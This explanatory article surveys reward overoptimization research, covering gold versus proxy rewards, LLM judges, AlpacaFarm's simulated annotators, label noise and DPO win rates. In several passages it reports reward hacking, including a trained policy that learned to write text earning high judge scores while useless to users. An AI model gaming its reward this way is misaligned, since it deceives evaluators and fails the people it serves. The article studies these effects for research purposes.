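# Large Language Model Judges as the Gold Reward in Overoptimization Experiments

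## What does it mean to treat a language model judge as the true reward?

Reward overoptimization happens when developers train a language model too hard against an imperfect measure of quality. The measured score keeps rising, but the answers stop improving or get worse. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. To study the effect, researchers score the same answers with a proxy reward, which training pushes up, and a gold reward, which is kept out of training and used to check whether the answers really improved. Human raters are the obvious source of a gold reward, but fitting a curve takes far more ratings than most groups can pay for. Many experiments now use a second language model instead, called a gold judge, which is prompted to grade the answers. How much such an experiment can establish depends on what the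 judge's grades measure.

### Training on preferences

A program can check some answers, such as the answer to a maths problem with a known result, and a reward computed this way is called a verifiable reward. Essays, summaries and advice can't be checked this way, so developers ask people to read two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. They then fit a reward model, a language model altered to output a single number, to those choices. They usually use the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a rater prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the two answers' scores and σ is the logistic function. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a two-point lead for answer 1 gives about 88%.

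The model under training is called the policy. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a loop in which the policy answers a batch of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an optimizer adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Two algorithms for this last step recur in this literature. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains a second network, the value model, to predict the expected reward at each token, and makes tokens more likely when the actual reward exceeds the prediction. It clips the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one to a narrow band around 1, which limits how far one batch can move the policy. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) keeps the clipping but drops the value model. It samples several answers to the same prompt and grades each by subtracting the group's mean reward from the answer's reward,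 then dividing by the group's standard deviation.

Best-of-n sampling draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest reward, without changing the model's weights. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measuring both probabilities relative to the starting model's.

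All of these methods move the policy away from the starting model, and KL divergence measures how far. For each answer the trained policy writes, we divide the answer's probability under that policy by its probability under the starting model and take the logarithm. The KL divergence is the average of these logarithms over many answers, measured in nats if the logarithms are natural. At 20 nats, a typical answer is about half a billion times more likely than it was before training. The ratio can be this large because an answer's probability is a product over all its tokens. Developers often subtract a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward to keep the policy close to the starting model. For best-of-n, the divergence depends only on n and equals log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 1.8 nats for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000.

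### A gold reward model in place of people

The standard experiment comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which OpenAI had trained for InstructGPT, as the "gold" reward model in place of human raters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. They trained proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on these labels. They then optimized a policy against a proxy, using PPO or best-of-n, and recorded the proxy and gold scores as the policy drifted. They did not use the gold model to optimize the policy.

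They plotted both scores against d, the square root of the KL divergence, after shifting the scores so that the starting policy averages zero and scaling the gold score to unit variance. The proxy reward climbs and goes on climbing. The gold reward climbs, flattens and falls. Two simple curves fit the gold reward R:

- best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

In both, α sets how fast quality improves at first and β sets how strongly overoptimization reduces the gain. Suppose the second curve has α = 1 and β = 0.4, which are round numbers, not fitted ones. The slope is α − β − β log d, which reaches zero when log d = α/β − 1 = 1.5. The peak is therefore at d ≈ 4.5, a KL divergence of about 20 nats, and the gold gain there is 4.5 × (1 − 0.4 × 1.5), or about 1.8 standard deviations of the gold score. If training continues to d = 8, the gain falls to 1.3. Near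 d = 12, the policy is back to its starting quality, while its proxy reward is at its highest.

The peak is very sensitive to β. Lowering β to 0.3 moves the best stopping point to d ≈ 10, with a gain of about 3.1. This matters because a better proxy lowers β. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could hold α constant across all proxy sizes and let only β fall as the proxy grew.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n form using data up to n = 1,000, and it held when they checked it at n = 60,000, about 10 nats of KL divergence. The reinforcement learning form has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it probably fails close to that point, as they note. Values of d also can't be compared directly between the two methods, because reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar change in reward.

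The gold reward falls only if the proxy is systematically wrong on answers unlike those it was trained on. Noise alone would not cause the fall. If the proxy reward were the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, a fixed share of the gain from selecting on it would be noise, so the gold reward would rise more slowly than the proxy, but it would still rise. Gao and colleagues use length as an example of a systematic error. If longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. When a policy earns reward through such a flaw instead of by doing the task better, it is usually called reward hacking.

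The design is still in use. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ran a larger version with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the attainable gain in gold reward grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of the KL budget and the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If so, collecting ten times as much preference data raises the useful KL budget by only about 2.3 nats.

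### Why a prompted judge, and how it gives a verdict

Building a gold reward model requires collecting many human comparisons and training a large model on them, and its scores mean little on prompts far from its training data. A general-purpose language model needs only written instructions to act as the judge. The same model can grade a poem and a cover letter, and a researcher can change the standard by rewriting the prompt. It is also cheap. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023), which presents a simulator for preference training, reports that its simulated annotators, language models prompted to supply preference labels in place of human raters, cost $6 per 1,000 labels, a fiftieth of what people cost.

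*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes the basic ways to prompt a judge. In pairwise comparison, the judge receives a question and two answers and outputs which is better, or a tie. In single-answer grading, it receives one answer and outputs a score. Either prompt can include a reference solution if one exists. Pairwise comparison becomes harder to scale as models are added, because the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of models. Single scores may miss small differences and tend to shift when the judge model changes. Some judges favour whichever answer comes first, so Zheng and colleagues ran each comparison in both orders and counted a win only when the same answer won both times.

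In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), Liu, Yu and colleagues had judges score answers in whole numbers from 0 to 9, under rules about following instructions precisely, helpfulness, accuracy and harmlessness. Whole numbers make a coarse training signal, so for the policy's reward they averaged the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave to each. A judge that puts 60% on a 7 and 40% on an 8 gives a reward of 7.4. They also tried pairwise judging, where an answer's reward is the share of the other answers in its group that it beats. Training this way took about six times as long. *Grad2Reward* (2026) describes a third format, in which the judge outputs true or false for a criterion in a rubric and each criterion met adds a fixed amount of reward.

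Many studies report the gold measurement as a win rate, which is the share of prompts on which the judge prefers the policy's answer to that of a fixed baseline model. A win rate is easy to interpret, but unlike Gao's gold score, it cannot go above 100%.

### Labeller, evaluator, or both

Gao's gold reward model labelled the data that trained the proxy and then graded the policy. A prompted judge can replace it for either task or both.

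A judge used only as a labeller supplies the comparisons, and the result is graded by people or by some other measure. Developers already use this arrangement outside research on overoptimization. Lambert describes a mixed record, in which academic work finds that AI-labelled preference data performs about as well as human data, while the leading companies still treat their human data as a competitive advantage. A judge used only as an evaluator grades policies whose training signal came from elsewhere. For example, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained policies with DPO and related methods and fitted Gao's second curve to GPT-4 win rates.

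Liu and colleagues had their gold judge, the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, score answers from a public preference dataset, then fine-tuned smaller judges of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on those scores. The small judges supplied the reward for GRPO, and the same gold judge graded the resulting policies on 1,000 held-out prompts. This is Gao's design with prompted language models in place of reward models. The small judges are language models too, but their scores are the proxy reward because the policy trains against them. A judge is gold because of its role in the experiment, so a model that is gold in one study can be the proxy in another.

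The meaning of a falling gold curve depends partly on whether the judge also labels the training data. If one judge both labels and evaluates, the proxy is trained on the same preference that the evaluation measures, so a gap between the proxy and gold scores comes from the proxy's failure to learn that preference. If people label and a judge evaluates, the gap also includes disagreements between the people and the judge. Using a single judge therefore makes the gap easier to interpret, but any quirk of the judge enters the labels, passes into the proxy and the policy, and then scores well in evaluation. Some researchers avoid this by splitting the jobs between unrelated models. In *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text* (2026), one judge supplies part of the training reward, and another, from a different model family than the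 policy, does the evaluation. This is meant to avoid self-preference, a judge's tendency to score its own outputs, or those of related models, above equally good ones from other models.

### Gold by definition and gold by approximation

Gao and colleagues did not claim that their 6-billion-parameter model had good taste. They defined the ground truth as its output. The sample answers they print for a single riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", show what follows from that. Here a proxy of 12 million parameters picks the best of n answers:

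| n | Gist of the chosen answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a muddle about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | a sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | something for stirring liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | a tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | a bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | a pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

Scores on a single question vary erratically, and the smooth curves appear only in averages over many questions. In the last row, the answer to the riddle is a sponge, but the gold reward model gave the pothole a higher score. Within the experiment, the pothole is the better answer because the gold reward is the target, and the policy improved by finding it. The judge is then gold by definition, meaning that its preference is itself what the policy should satisfy, so it cannot be wrong. A reader who thinks the gold reward model made a mistake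 is instead treating it as gold by approximation, meaning that it is a fallible stand-in for human preference or correctness.

The gap between the proxy reward and true quality splits into two parts:

proxy − truth = (proxy − gold) + (gold − truth)

An experiment like Gao's measures the gap between the proxy reward and the gold reward. If the judge is gold by definition, there is no further gap between the gold reward and the true reward, because they are the same thing. If the judge is gold by approximation, that second gap can be any size, and neither the proxy curve nor the gold curve shows it. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their work, because labels can differ from what people actually want and the setup does not capture the resulting overoptimization.

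Liu and colleagues' experiments show that the two readings can lead to opposite conclusions about the same run. When the small judges output a score directly, the policies ended with nearly full marks from the judge that trained them and falling marks from gpt-oss-120b, which is overoptimization on either reading. When the small judges reasoned in writing before scoring, having learned to do so from gpt-oss-120b's own reasoning, both scores rose together, and the gold score rose fastest late in training. Under gold by definition, this is a success, with no overoptimization at any point in the run. But when the researchers read the answers, they found that the strongest policy had learned to write text that earned high marks from the judge and was useless to the person who had asked. Under gold by approximation, the same run is an almost complete failure that was not visible in the gold curve.

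Neither reading is a mistake. Whether a bigger training judge postpones the downturn is a question about how well one model can learn another's preferences under optimization pressure, and a judge that is gold by definition is enough to answer it. Even for that question, similarity between the models is a concern. Gao and colleagues' gold and proxy models shared an architecture, and they warn that correlation between reward models might keep the results from carrying over to human raters. Liu and colleagues chose a gold judge from outside the Qwen3 family for a similar reason, since their small judges were Qwen3 models.

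A study goes wrong when it measures a judge's preference but draws conclusions about answer quality. A higher score from gpt-oss-120b does not by itself show that a method gives better answers. That claim needs evidence from outside the judge, such as human ratings or results on tasks with known answers. On those tasks, researchers can measure the judge's false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers it accepts as right. How researchers use a judge often shows whether they treat its preference as the target or as a measure of quality. After early runs produced answers built to manipulate the grade, Liu and colleagues added rules against them to the judge's prompt, which suggests that the judge's preference was not their whole target.

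The difference also shows up in ordinary model development. Lambert observes in *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation* that preference training reliably raises scores on chat benchmarks judged by a language model, but does not bring proportionate gains in Chatbot Arena, where people vote on the answers, or in everyday use.

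## How does AlpacaFarm simulate human raters, and when does its simulation show overoptimization?

Dubois and colleagues built AlpacaFarm so that researchers could compare training methods cheaply in simulation and then retrain the best ones on human preferences. The simulation therefore has to reproduce training failures as well as gains. AlpacaFarm shows overoptimization when it uses a noisy pool of simulated annotators. The win rate then rises and falls, as it does with human annotators, but it keeps rising when a single GPT-4 prompt replaces the pool.

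### How the simulator works

Dubois and colleagues made the starting policy by fine-tuning LLaMA 7B, a small open-weight model from Meta, on 10,000 example answers. The policy writes two answers to each of another 10,000 instructions, and a simulated annotator picks the better one. A reward model trained on these choices supplies the proxy reward for PPO, best-of-n or expert iteration (fine-tuning the policy on its own best-of-n answers).

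AlpacaFarm simulates human raters with 13 annotators. Five are prompts for GPT-4, four for ChatGPT and four for Davinci003, an older OpenAI model. The prompts differ in format, worked examples and the number of comparisons per call. One GPT-4 prompt includes an instruction to prefer long answers, and another includes an instruction to prefer short ones. Each annotator samples at temperature 1, so its verdict on the same pair of answers can vary. The simulator shuffles the order of the two answers to offset any preference for the first.

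The simulator then flips 25% of the training labels to imitate people who contradict themselves. In practice, it replaces half of the labels with coin tosses. Half of the tosses match the label they replace, so this has the same effect as flipping 25% of the labels and needs half as many model calls.

For evaluation, the same 13 annotators compare the policy's answers with Davinci003's on 805 instructions. Dubois and colleagues left out the flips here because uniform noise does not change how systems rank. The labeller and the gold judge are therefore the same pool of prompted models, apart from the noise added to the labeller. The instructions come from five public test sets, in a mix chosen to resemble requests people had typed into a public demo. Across systems, win rates on these instructions closely track win rates on 200 real demo requests (r² = 0.97).

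### How well it matches people

Dubois and colleagues hired 16 crowdworkers after screening them for agreement with the researchers' own judgments. A held-out crowdworker agreed with the majority of three others 66% of the time. The evaluation pool agreed with the human majority 65% of the time, and one of the GPT-4 prompts reached 68%.

A simulator that agrees with people on single comparisons may still rank training methods differently than people would. To check this, Dubois and colleagues used each of several methods to train one model on simulated labels and another on human labels. Simulated raters graded the first model against Davinci003, and human raters graded the second against it. Both kinds of rater also graded several other models.

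| System | Simulated win rate (%) | Human win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 79.0 | 69.8 |
| ChatGPT | 61.4 | 52.9 |
| PPO | 46.8 | 55.1 |
| Best-of-1,024 | 45.0 | 50.7 |
| Expert iteration | 41.9 | 45.7 |
| LLaMA 7B fine-tuned on 52,000 examples | 39.2 | 40.7 |
| LLaMA 7B fine-tuned on 10,000 examples (the starting policy) | 36.7 | 44.3 |
| Fine-tuning on the preferred answers | 36.6 | 37.9 |
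| Davinci001 | 24.4 | 32.5 |
| LLaMA 7B | 11.3 | 6.5 |

The rank correlation between the two columns is 0.98, and only two pairs of systems change places. Crowdworkers preferred the model fine-tuned on 10,000 examples to the one fine-tuned on 52,000, while the simulator ranked them the other way around. Most of these win rates have a margin of error of about 1.7 points, so this reversal could be chance. The other reversal is less likely to be chance, because crowdworkers put PPO two points above ChatGPT and the simulator put it almost 15 points below.

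The correlation of 0.98 is also partly due to easy comparisons, such as GPT-4 against a LLaMA model with no fine-tuning. Leaving out the systems that Dubois and colleagues did not train lowers the correlation to 0.94. Only four of the systems in the table learned from preference labels, and their order is the same in both columns.

AlpacaFarm's simulator matches human raters less well on win rates than on the ranking of methods. Against Davinci003, PPO wins 46.8% of comparisons in the simulator and 55.1% with human raters. Most of this gap seems to come from the raters rather than the training labels, because the starting policy is the same model in both evaluations and already shows a gap of 7.6 points. Relative to that starting policy, PPO gains 10.1 points in the simulator and 10.8 with human raters, while expert iteration gains 5.2 and only 1.4. A win rate in AlpacaFarm is therefore a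 poor estimate of the human win rate, though it may still be a useful guide to which method helps most.

### When the fall appears

For the overoptimization experiment, Dubois and colleagues used three sources of labels: the crowdworkers, the noisy pool, and a single GPT-4 prompt at temperature 0. They optimized policies with PPO, best-of-n and expert iteration. Each source also graded the resulting policies, with the pool's label flips turned off. Dubois and colleagues then plotted the win rate against the proxy reward.

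With human labels and human raters, the win rate rises and then falls, and it does the same with the noisy pool. With GPT-4 as both labeller and judge, the win rate never falls in the range tested. Someone who had only the GPT-4 curves would conclude that it is safe to optimize for much longer than it is with human feedback, where PPO peaked 40 to 80 steps into a 390-step run. They would also pick the wrong method, since best-of-1,024 looks much better than PPO under GPT-4 but does worse than PPO with human raters.

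Dubois and colleagues suspected that the difference came from how consistent the labels were. For each source, they measured how often one label disagreed with the majority of three others, and called this the variance. The table also roughly converts each variance into the rate at which a single label differs from the source's usual label for a pair, assuming that rate is the same for every pair.

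| Source of training labels | Measured variance | Approximate rate of departure | Does the win rate fall? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single GPT-4 prompt | 0.10 | 8% | No |
| Pool without flips | 0.26 | 20% | No |
| Crowdworkers | 0.35 | 27% | Yes |
| Pool with 25% flips | 0.43 | 35% | Yes |

The result for the pool without flips comes from a separate best-of-n experiment, in which AlpacaFarm added the two kinds of variability one at a time. Using 13 annotators instead of one did not produce a fall. Adding flips to the single GPT-4 prompt seemed to produce one, and combining flips with the full pool had the strongest effect. The flips therefore account for most of the fall, and the variety of models and prompts contributes much less.

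### Why flipped labels do damage

Suppose an annotator prefers answer 1 with probability p. After 25% of the labels are flipped, answer 1 wins with probability 0.75p + 0.25(1 − p), which equals 0.25 + 0.5p. A preference of 80% becomes 65%, and a preference of 50% stays at 50%. The flips never change which answer wins more often, so a reward model with unlimited labels would still learn the right ranking.

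Flipping 25% of the labels halves the margin, which is the distance between the preference rate and 50%. This is a problem when labels are limited. The random error in an observed rate shrinks only with the square root of the number of labels, so it takes about four times as many labels to see the same preference equally clearly. More generally, a flip rate of ε multiplies the margin by 1 − 2ε and the number of labels needed by 1/(1 − 2ε)², which is about 2.4 times as many labels at 17.5% flips and 11 times as many at 35%.

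The same factor appears in the theory of DPO. A proof in *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) shows that label flips scale the curvature of the training loss by 1 − 2ε, and a flatter loss determines the model's parameters less precisely. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a corrected loss that subtracts the expected contribution of the flipped labels and divides by 1 − 2ε. This removes the bias but can't recover the lost information, and at a flip rate of 50% the labels contain no information.

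By this estimate, AlpacaFarm's 10,000 noisy labels are equivalent to about 2,500 clean ones. Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance, and that training on more comparisons reduced overoptimization. Their threshold may not transfer exactly, because their models and data were different. But the flipped labels bring AlpacaFarm's proxy closer to the range where their reward models did badly.

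Random label flips can make quality fall because training a reward model on the flipped labels can turn random errors into a systematic one. Suppose that, by chance, the flips favour answers with bullet points in a few hundred training pairs. The proxy may then give every bulleted answer extra reward, and a policy can exploit that on every prompt. Independent noise in the reward itself would only slow the rise in quality.

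Ordinary accuracy tests may not reveal the damage from label noise. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) reports that flipped labels barely affected a reward model's accuracy up to fairly high noise rates, but did change its confidence. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) describes a similar problem outside language modelling. A reward learned from mislabelled preferences was closer to the true reward on the training data than one learned from clean labels, but further from it on the behaviour that reinforcement learning produced.

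The best evidence that label noise contributes to overoptimization in language models comes from *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023), which kept the gold reward fixed and changed only the noise in the labels. The gold reward was a 7-billion-parameter reward model that the AlpacaFarm team had trained on human preferences. The researchers used it to label pairs of answers to AlpacaFarm instructions, then trained five proxy reward models with different random seeds on the original labels and five more on a version with 25% of the labels flipped. With flipped labels, the proxies disagreed much more from the start of PPO, which suggests that the labels had left more of the reward undetermined. In best-of-n sampling, when the researchers picked answers by the five proxies' average score, the gold reward fell at high n with noisy labels but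 not with clean ones. When they used the lowest of the five scores instead, the gold reward did not fall in either case.

Aouad and colleagues also compared clean and noisy labels under a fixed gold reward. They drew each noisy label from the Bradley–Terry probability, so mistakes were most common where the two answers had similar scores. Of the noisy labels, 33.6% differed from the clean ones. The peak gold reward still grew in the same way with the number of comparisons, though the curve fit the data slightly less well. They suggest that noisy labels need more samples before the errors average out, which agrees with the calculation above.

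### Does noise explain the difference?

These results are good evidence that noise worsens overoptimization, but it is less clear that noise explains why the human curve falls and the GPT-4 curve does not.

The gold reward can fall even when the labels contain no noise, as it did in Gao and colleagues' experiments. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) also reports a fall under PPO with a gold reward model trained partly on AlpacaFarm's GPT-4 labels, so overoptimization can evidently occur with preferences learned from GPT-4. The proxy was TinyLlama, a much smaller model. The gold reward fell earlier than it did on a larger dataset, which the paper attributes to a less accurate proxy.

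The GPT-4 curve might also turn down beyond the range that Dubois and colleagues tested. Best-of-1,024 corresponds to a KL divergence of about 5.9 nats, while Gao and colleagues went to about 10. Clean labels from a consistent judge should give a better proxy, which moves the peak to a higher KL divergence.

The amount of noise doesn't fit the explanation very well either. Dubois and colleagues tried flip rates of 0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35%, and settled on 25% because it was the lowest that produced a fall. The resemblance to the human curve is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, since they chose the noise level to produce that resemblance. A rate of 17.5% was not enough, but if they applied those flips to the full pool, the labels should have a variance of about 0.39, compared with 0.35 for the crowdworkers. The simulated crowd would then be noisier than the real one and still show no overoptimization.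 These figures are rough, but something besides the amount of disagreement seems to matter in the human data.

One possibility is that human errors are not random. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) reviews research showing that variation between annotators often has structure. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that the noise in public preference datasets ranges from slight to nearly 50%, and notes that disagreement is typically higher on complex or ambiguous prompts. AlpacaFarm, by contrast, is equally likely to flip the label on an obvious pair and a close one. If people make the same mistake on the same kind of answer, more labels won't average it out, and the proxy will learn it.

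There is some evidence against this. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024) compared three types of noise and found that they lowered performance by similar amounts at the same noise rate. When noise was below 30%, adding 10 percentage points of noise lowered performance by less than 10 points, but above 40% it could lower performance by 20 to 30 points. These results describe final performance, so the shape of the overoptimization curve could still depend on the type of noise.

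### A better proxy or a shared error?

The curve may also have kept rising because GPT-4 both supplied the labels and graded the answers, and so may have favored answers that shared its own quirks. The policy might have been getting worse by human standards at the same time.

Using the same source for training labels and evaluation can't fully explain the difference, because all three experiments do it. Win rates fell when crowdworkers graded policies trained on crowdworkers' labels, and they also fell with the noisy pool, which shares its underlying preferences with its evaluator. But a single prompt at temperature 0 is much more consistent than a crowd, so its quirks should be easier for a reward model to learn, and the same prompt will score them highly again at evaluation.

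Dubois and colleagues ran one test that bears on this. They had people grade policies trained on different labels, again against Davinci003:

| Policy | Human win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| PPO, human labels | 55 |
| Best-of-16, human labels | 51 |
| PPO, GPT-4 labels | 50 |
| Starting policy | 44 |
| PPO, noisy pool's labels | 43 |

The GPT-4 labels improved on the starting policy by about six points, and the noisy labels gave no improvement. People did the grading, so GPT-4's preference for its own quirks can't explain the difference. The result supports the view that consistent labels produce a better proxy. Dubois and colleagues see a trade-off, because the simulator that best reproduces human overoptimization also trains the worse policy.

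The test can't show whether outputs kept improving as the GPT-4 curve rose, because the GPT-4-trained policy in the table comes from step 30 of PPO, before the policies trained on human labels peaked. Human ratings of later checkpoints, or of best-of-n at increasing n, would show whether the improvement was real or GPT-4 as judge was missing overoptimization.

The bottom row of the table shows that a shared preference can mislead even when the simulator does produce a fall. The policy in that row was PPO's best in the simulator, at the peak of the pool's curve and about ten points above the starting policy, but people saw no gain. Only human ratings revealed this gap between the gold reward and human preference.

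Training settings tuned in the simulator also transfer poorly to human labels. Dubois and colleagues chose a KL penalty of 0.002 in simulation and 0.02 with human labels, and attributed such differences to the scale of the proxy reward. The simulator's label flipping probably contributes, because with 25% of the labels flipped, no answer can be preferred over another more than 75% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the rewards of two answers should then differ by at most about 1.1.

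Dubois and colleagues state that AlpacaFarm's simulator assumes access to an "oracle" language model far more capable than the policy. GPT-4 was far more capable than LLaMA 7B, but a developer training a state-of-the-art model has no such judge.

### Repeated rounds of training

Later studies have often used AlpacaFarm's data and its reward model of human preferences without its 13 simulated annotators. Some also kept the label noise, such as *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), which used 25% noise to make the data more realistic. These studies examine overoptimization on AlpacaFarm's data, but they don't retest whether the simulated annotators behave like people.

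*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) used this setup to study repeated training. Many developers collect new preferences on the latest policy's answers, retrain the reward model and optimize again. The study ran four such rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy and proxy reward models of 70 and 160 million parameters. The AlpacaFarm reward model labelled answers to 1,000 instructions in each round and also served as the gold reward.

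Overoptimization shrank from round to round but never disappeared, and most of the improvement came in the first three rounds. In the first round, the gold reward fell below zero once the policy had moved more than about 200 nats from its start. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the original model kept a positive gold reward at similar distances. Training the proxy on the pooled labels from every round worked best, as one would expect if the proxy mainly lacks informative labels. Fresh labels also cover the kinds of answers that optimization has begun to produce, unlike extra labels on the original policy's answers.

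Starting each round from the original fine-tuned model was most reliable. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued from the previous round's policy, a policy that had already overoptimized did not recover, even though the proxy had new data.

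## What do GPT-4 win rates show, and what happens as they near 100%?

AlpacaFarm reports quality as a win rate against a fixed baseline, and many later experiments do the same with GPT-4 as the gold judge. In the middle of the scale, win rates change clearly with quality, and researchers have used them to show that DPO and similar methods overoptimize. Near 100%, win rates barely change with quality, so a real decline in quality can lower the win rate too little to detect.

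### Overoptimization without a reward model

DPO has no separate reward model for the policy to exploit. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced the method, left open whether overoptimization happens anyway, and whether a slight dip late in training in one of its win-rate curves was an example. Rafailov and colleagues studied the question using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC.

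All three methods work with the same quantity. For each training pair, we take the logarithm of how much more likely the preferred answer has become since training began, subtract the same logarithm for the rejected answer, and multiply by a penalty strength λ. If we call the result the margin m, the three methods minimize different functions of it:

- DPO: −log σ(m)
- IPO: (m − 1)²
- SLiC: max(0, 1 − m)

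DPO's loss keeps falling as the margin m between the two answers grows, so training never stops increasing m. SLiC stops increasing m once it reaches 1, and IPO reduces m if it exceeds 1. With a smaller λ, the probabilities must change more to reach the same margin, so the policy has a looser KL budget.

Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia models, a family of open models, on 92,000 human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. They tested every combination of three model sizes (1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters), three losses and seven KL budgets, set by λ, for a total of 63. Each run lasted one epoch, or one pass through the data, with four intermediate checkpoints. They then had each policy summarize 256 held-out posts and asked GPT-4 Turbo whether it preferred the policy's summary or the one in the dataset, shuffling the order. They used the policy's win rate in place of Gao's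 gold reward.

For all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL budget grew. With loose budgets, win rates peaked after about 25% of an epoch, then fell while the KL divergence kept rising. The 1-billion-parameter policy moved much further from its starting point at the same λ and began to decline almost immediately. The 6.9-billion-parameter policy was less prone to decline, and under IPO it showed little or none. IPO also kept the KL divergence lower than the other losses. Pulling m back towards 1, as IPO does, may help, since SLiC only stops pushing m up and performed much like DPO. Rafailov and colleagues saw similar curves when they trained a Gemma 2 model on dialogue data with DPO and SLiC.

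Training statistics barely predicted the decline. DPO has an implicit reward, which is λ times the logarithm of how much more likely an answer has become during training. Developers can measure how often this reward ranks the preferred answer above the rejected one, as they would for an ordinary reward model. Under DPO and SLiC, this accuracy was related to the win rate only a little or not at all. Under IPO the two were weakly related, but only because larger models did better on both.

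Rafailov and colleagues trace the problem to answers missing from the training data. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and the data contains one vote for answer 1 over answer 2 and one for the reverse. The loss depends only on the relative probability of answers 1 and 2, so a policy that gives each of them 50% does no better than one that gives almost all the probability to answer 3, which nobody rated. Real preference data covers a tiny share of possible answers, so many very different policies can fit it equally well. In a toy experiment with a small network and a single preference, all three losses moved substantial probability onto sequences absent from the data.

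Length is one feature that these policies exploit, but it doesn't explain the whole decline. When Rafailov and colleagues added a length penalty to DPO at 2.8 billion parameters, the win rate varied differently with KL divergence but still declined, perhaps more than without the penalty. They also found that length alone predicted the implicit reward better for the 1-billion-parameter model than for the larger ones, and better under tight KL budgets than under loose ones. They suggest that a policy with little capacity or a tight KL budget relies on the simplest features in its data.

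Gao's reinforcement learning formula fit the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the square root of the KL divergence, fit about as well, and Gao's best-of-n formula is itself a quadratic in d. The results therefore support a win rate that rises and then falls as d increases, but they can't show that the logarithmic form is correct.

The test set was also small, with only 256 prompts. At that size, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3 points, and the difference between two independent win rates has a standard error of about 4.4 points. A single drop in win rate would have to be almost 9 points to be clearly distinguishable from chance. The evidence for the hump is mainly that it recurs across loss functions and model sizes.

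### Checking GPT-4 against people

People supplied the preference labels in this experiment and GPT-4 judged the results, so some of the decline could reflect differences between human and GPT-4 preferences. The original DPO paper compared GPT-4's verdicts with people's on the same summarization task. It paired summaries from each of three policies with summaries from a PPO policy sampled at temperature 0, its best setting. GPT-4 judged the pairs using two prompts, one based only on how well each summary covered the important points and the other also on how concise it was.

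| | DPO | Fine-tuned, no preference training | PPO at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human win rate (%) | 58 | 43 | 17 |
| GPT-4 win rate, simple prompt (%) | 47 | 27 | 13 |
| GPT-4 win rate, concise prompt (%) | 54 | 32 | 12 |
| GPT-4 (concise) agrees with a person (%) | 67 | 79 | 85 |
| Two people agree (%) | 65 | not measured | 87 |

GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other, and both prompts ranked the three policies in the same order as people did. The win rates are less reliable. Even with the concise prompt, the better of the two, GPT-4's win rate for the fine-tuned policy was 11 points below the human one. With the simple prompt, GPT-4 preferred PPO to DPO, while people preferred DPO, because it favored longer, more repetitive summaries than people did. The paper therefore used the concise prompt for its main summarization results.

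This is reasonable evidence that GPT-4 can tell good summaries from bad ones on this task. It is weaker evidence about the falling part of an overoptimization curve, because none of the three policies came from late in a run, after the win rate had begun to fall. Agreement was also lower in the two fairly even comparisons (67% and 79%) than in the lopsided one (85%), so it may be lower for neighbouring checkpoints in a training run, which are usually close in quality.

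### Why win rates flatten near 100%

The DPO policy in that paper, which was about the size of the largest Pythia model, won about 61% of comparisons with the reference summaries. If Rafailov and colleagues' policies had similar win rates, the ceiling at 100% had little effect on their curves. The ceiling matters a great deal in the many other experiments that start from a stronger policy or use a weaker baseline.

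Suppose the judge prefers the policy's answer with probability w = σ(q), where σ is the logistic function and q is the policy's lead in quality over the baseline on the Bradley–Terry scale. The slope of the win rate w with respect to q is w(1 − w). At a win rate of 50%, a gain of 0.1 in q adds about 2.5 points. At 95% it adds about half a point, and at 99% about a tenth of a point.

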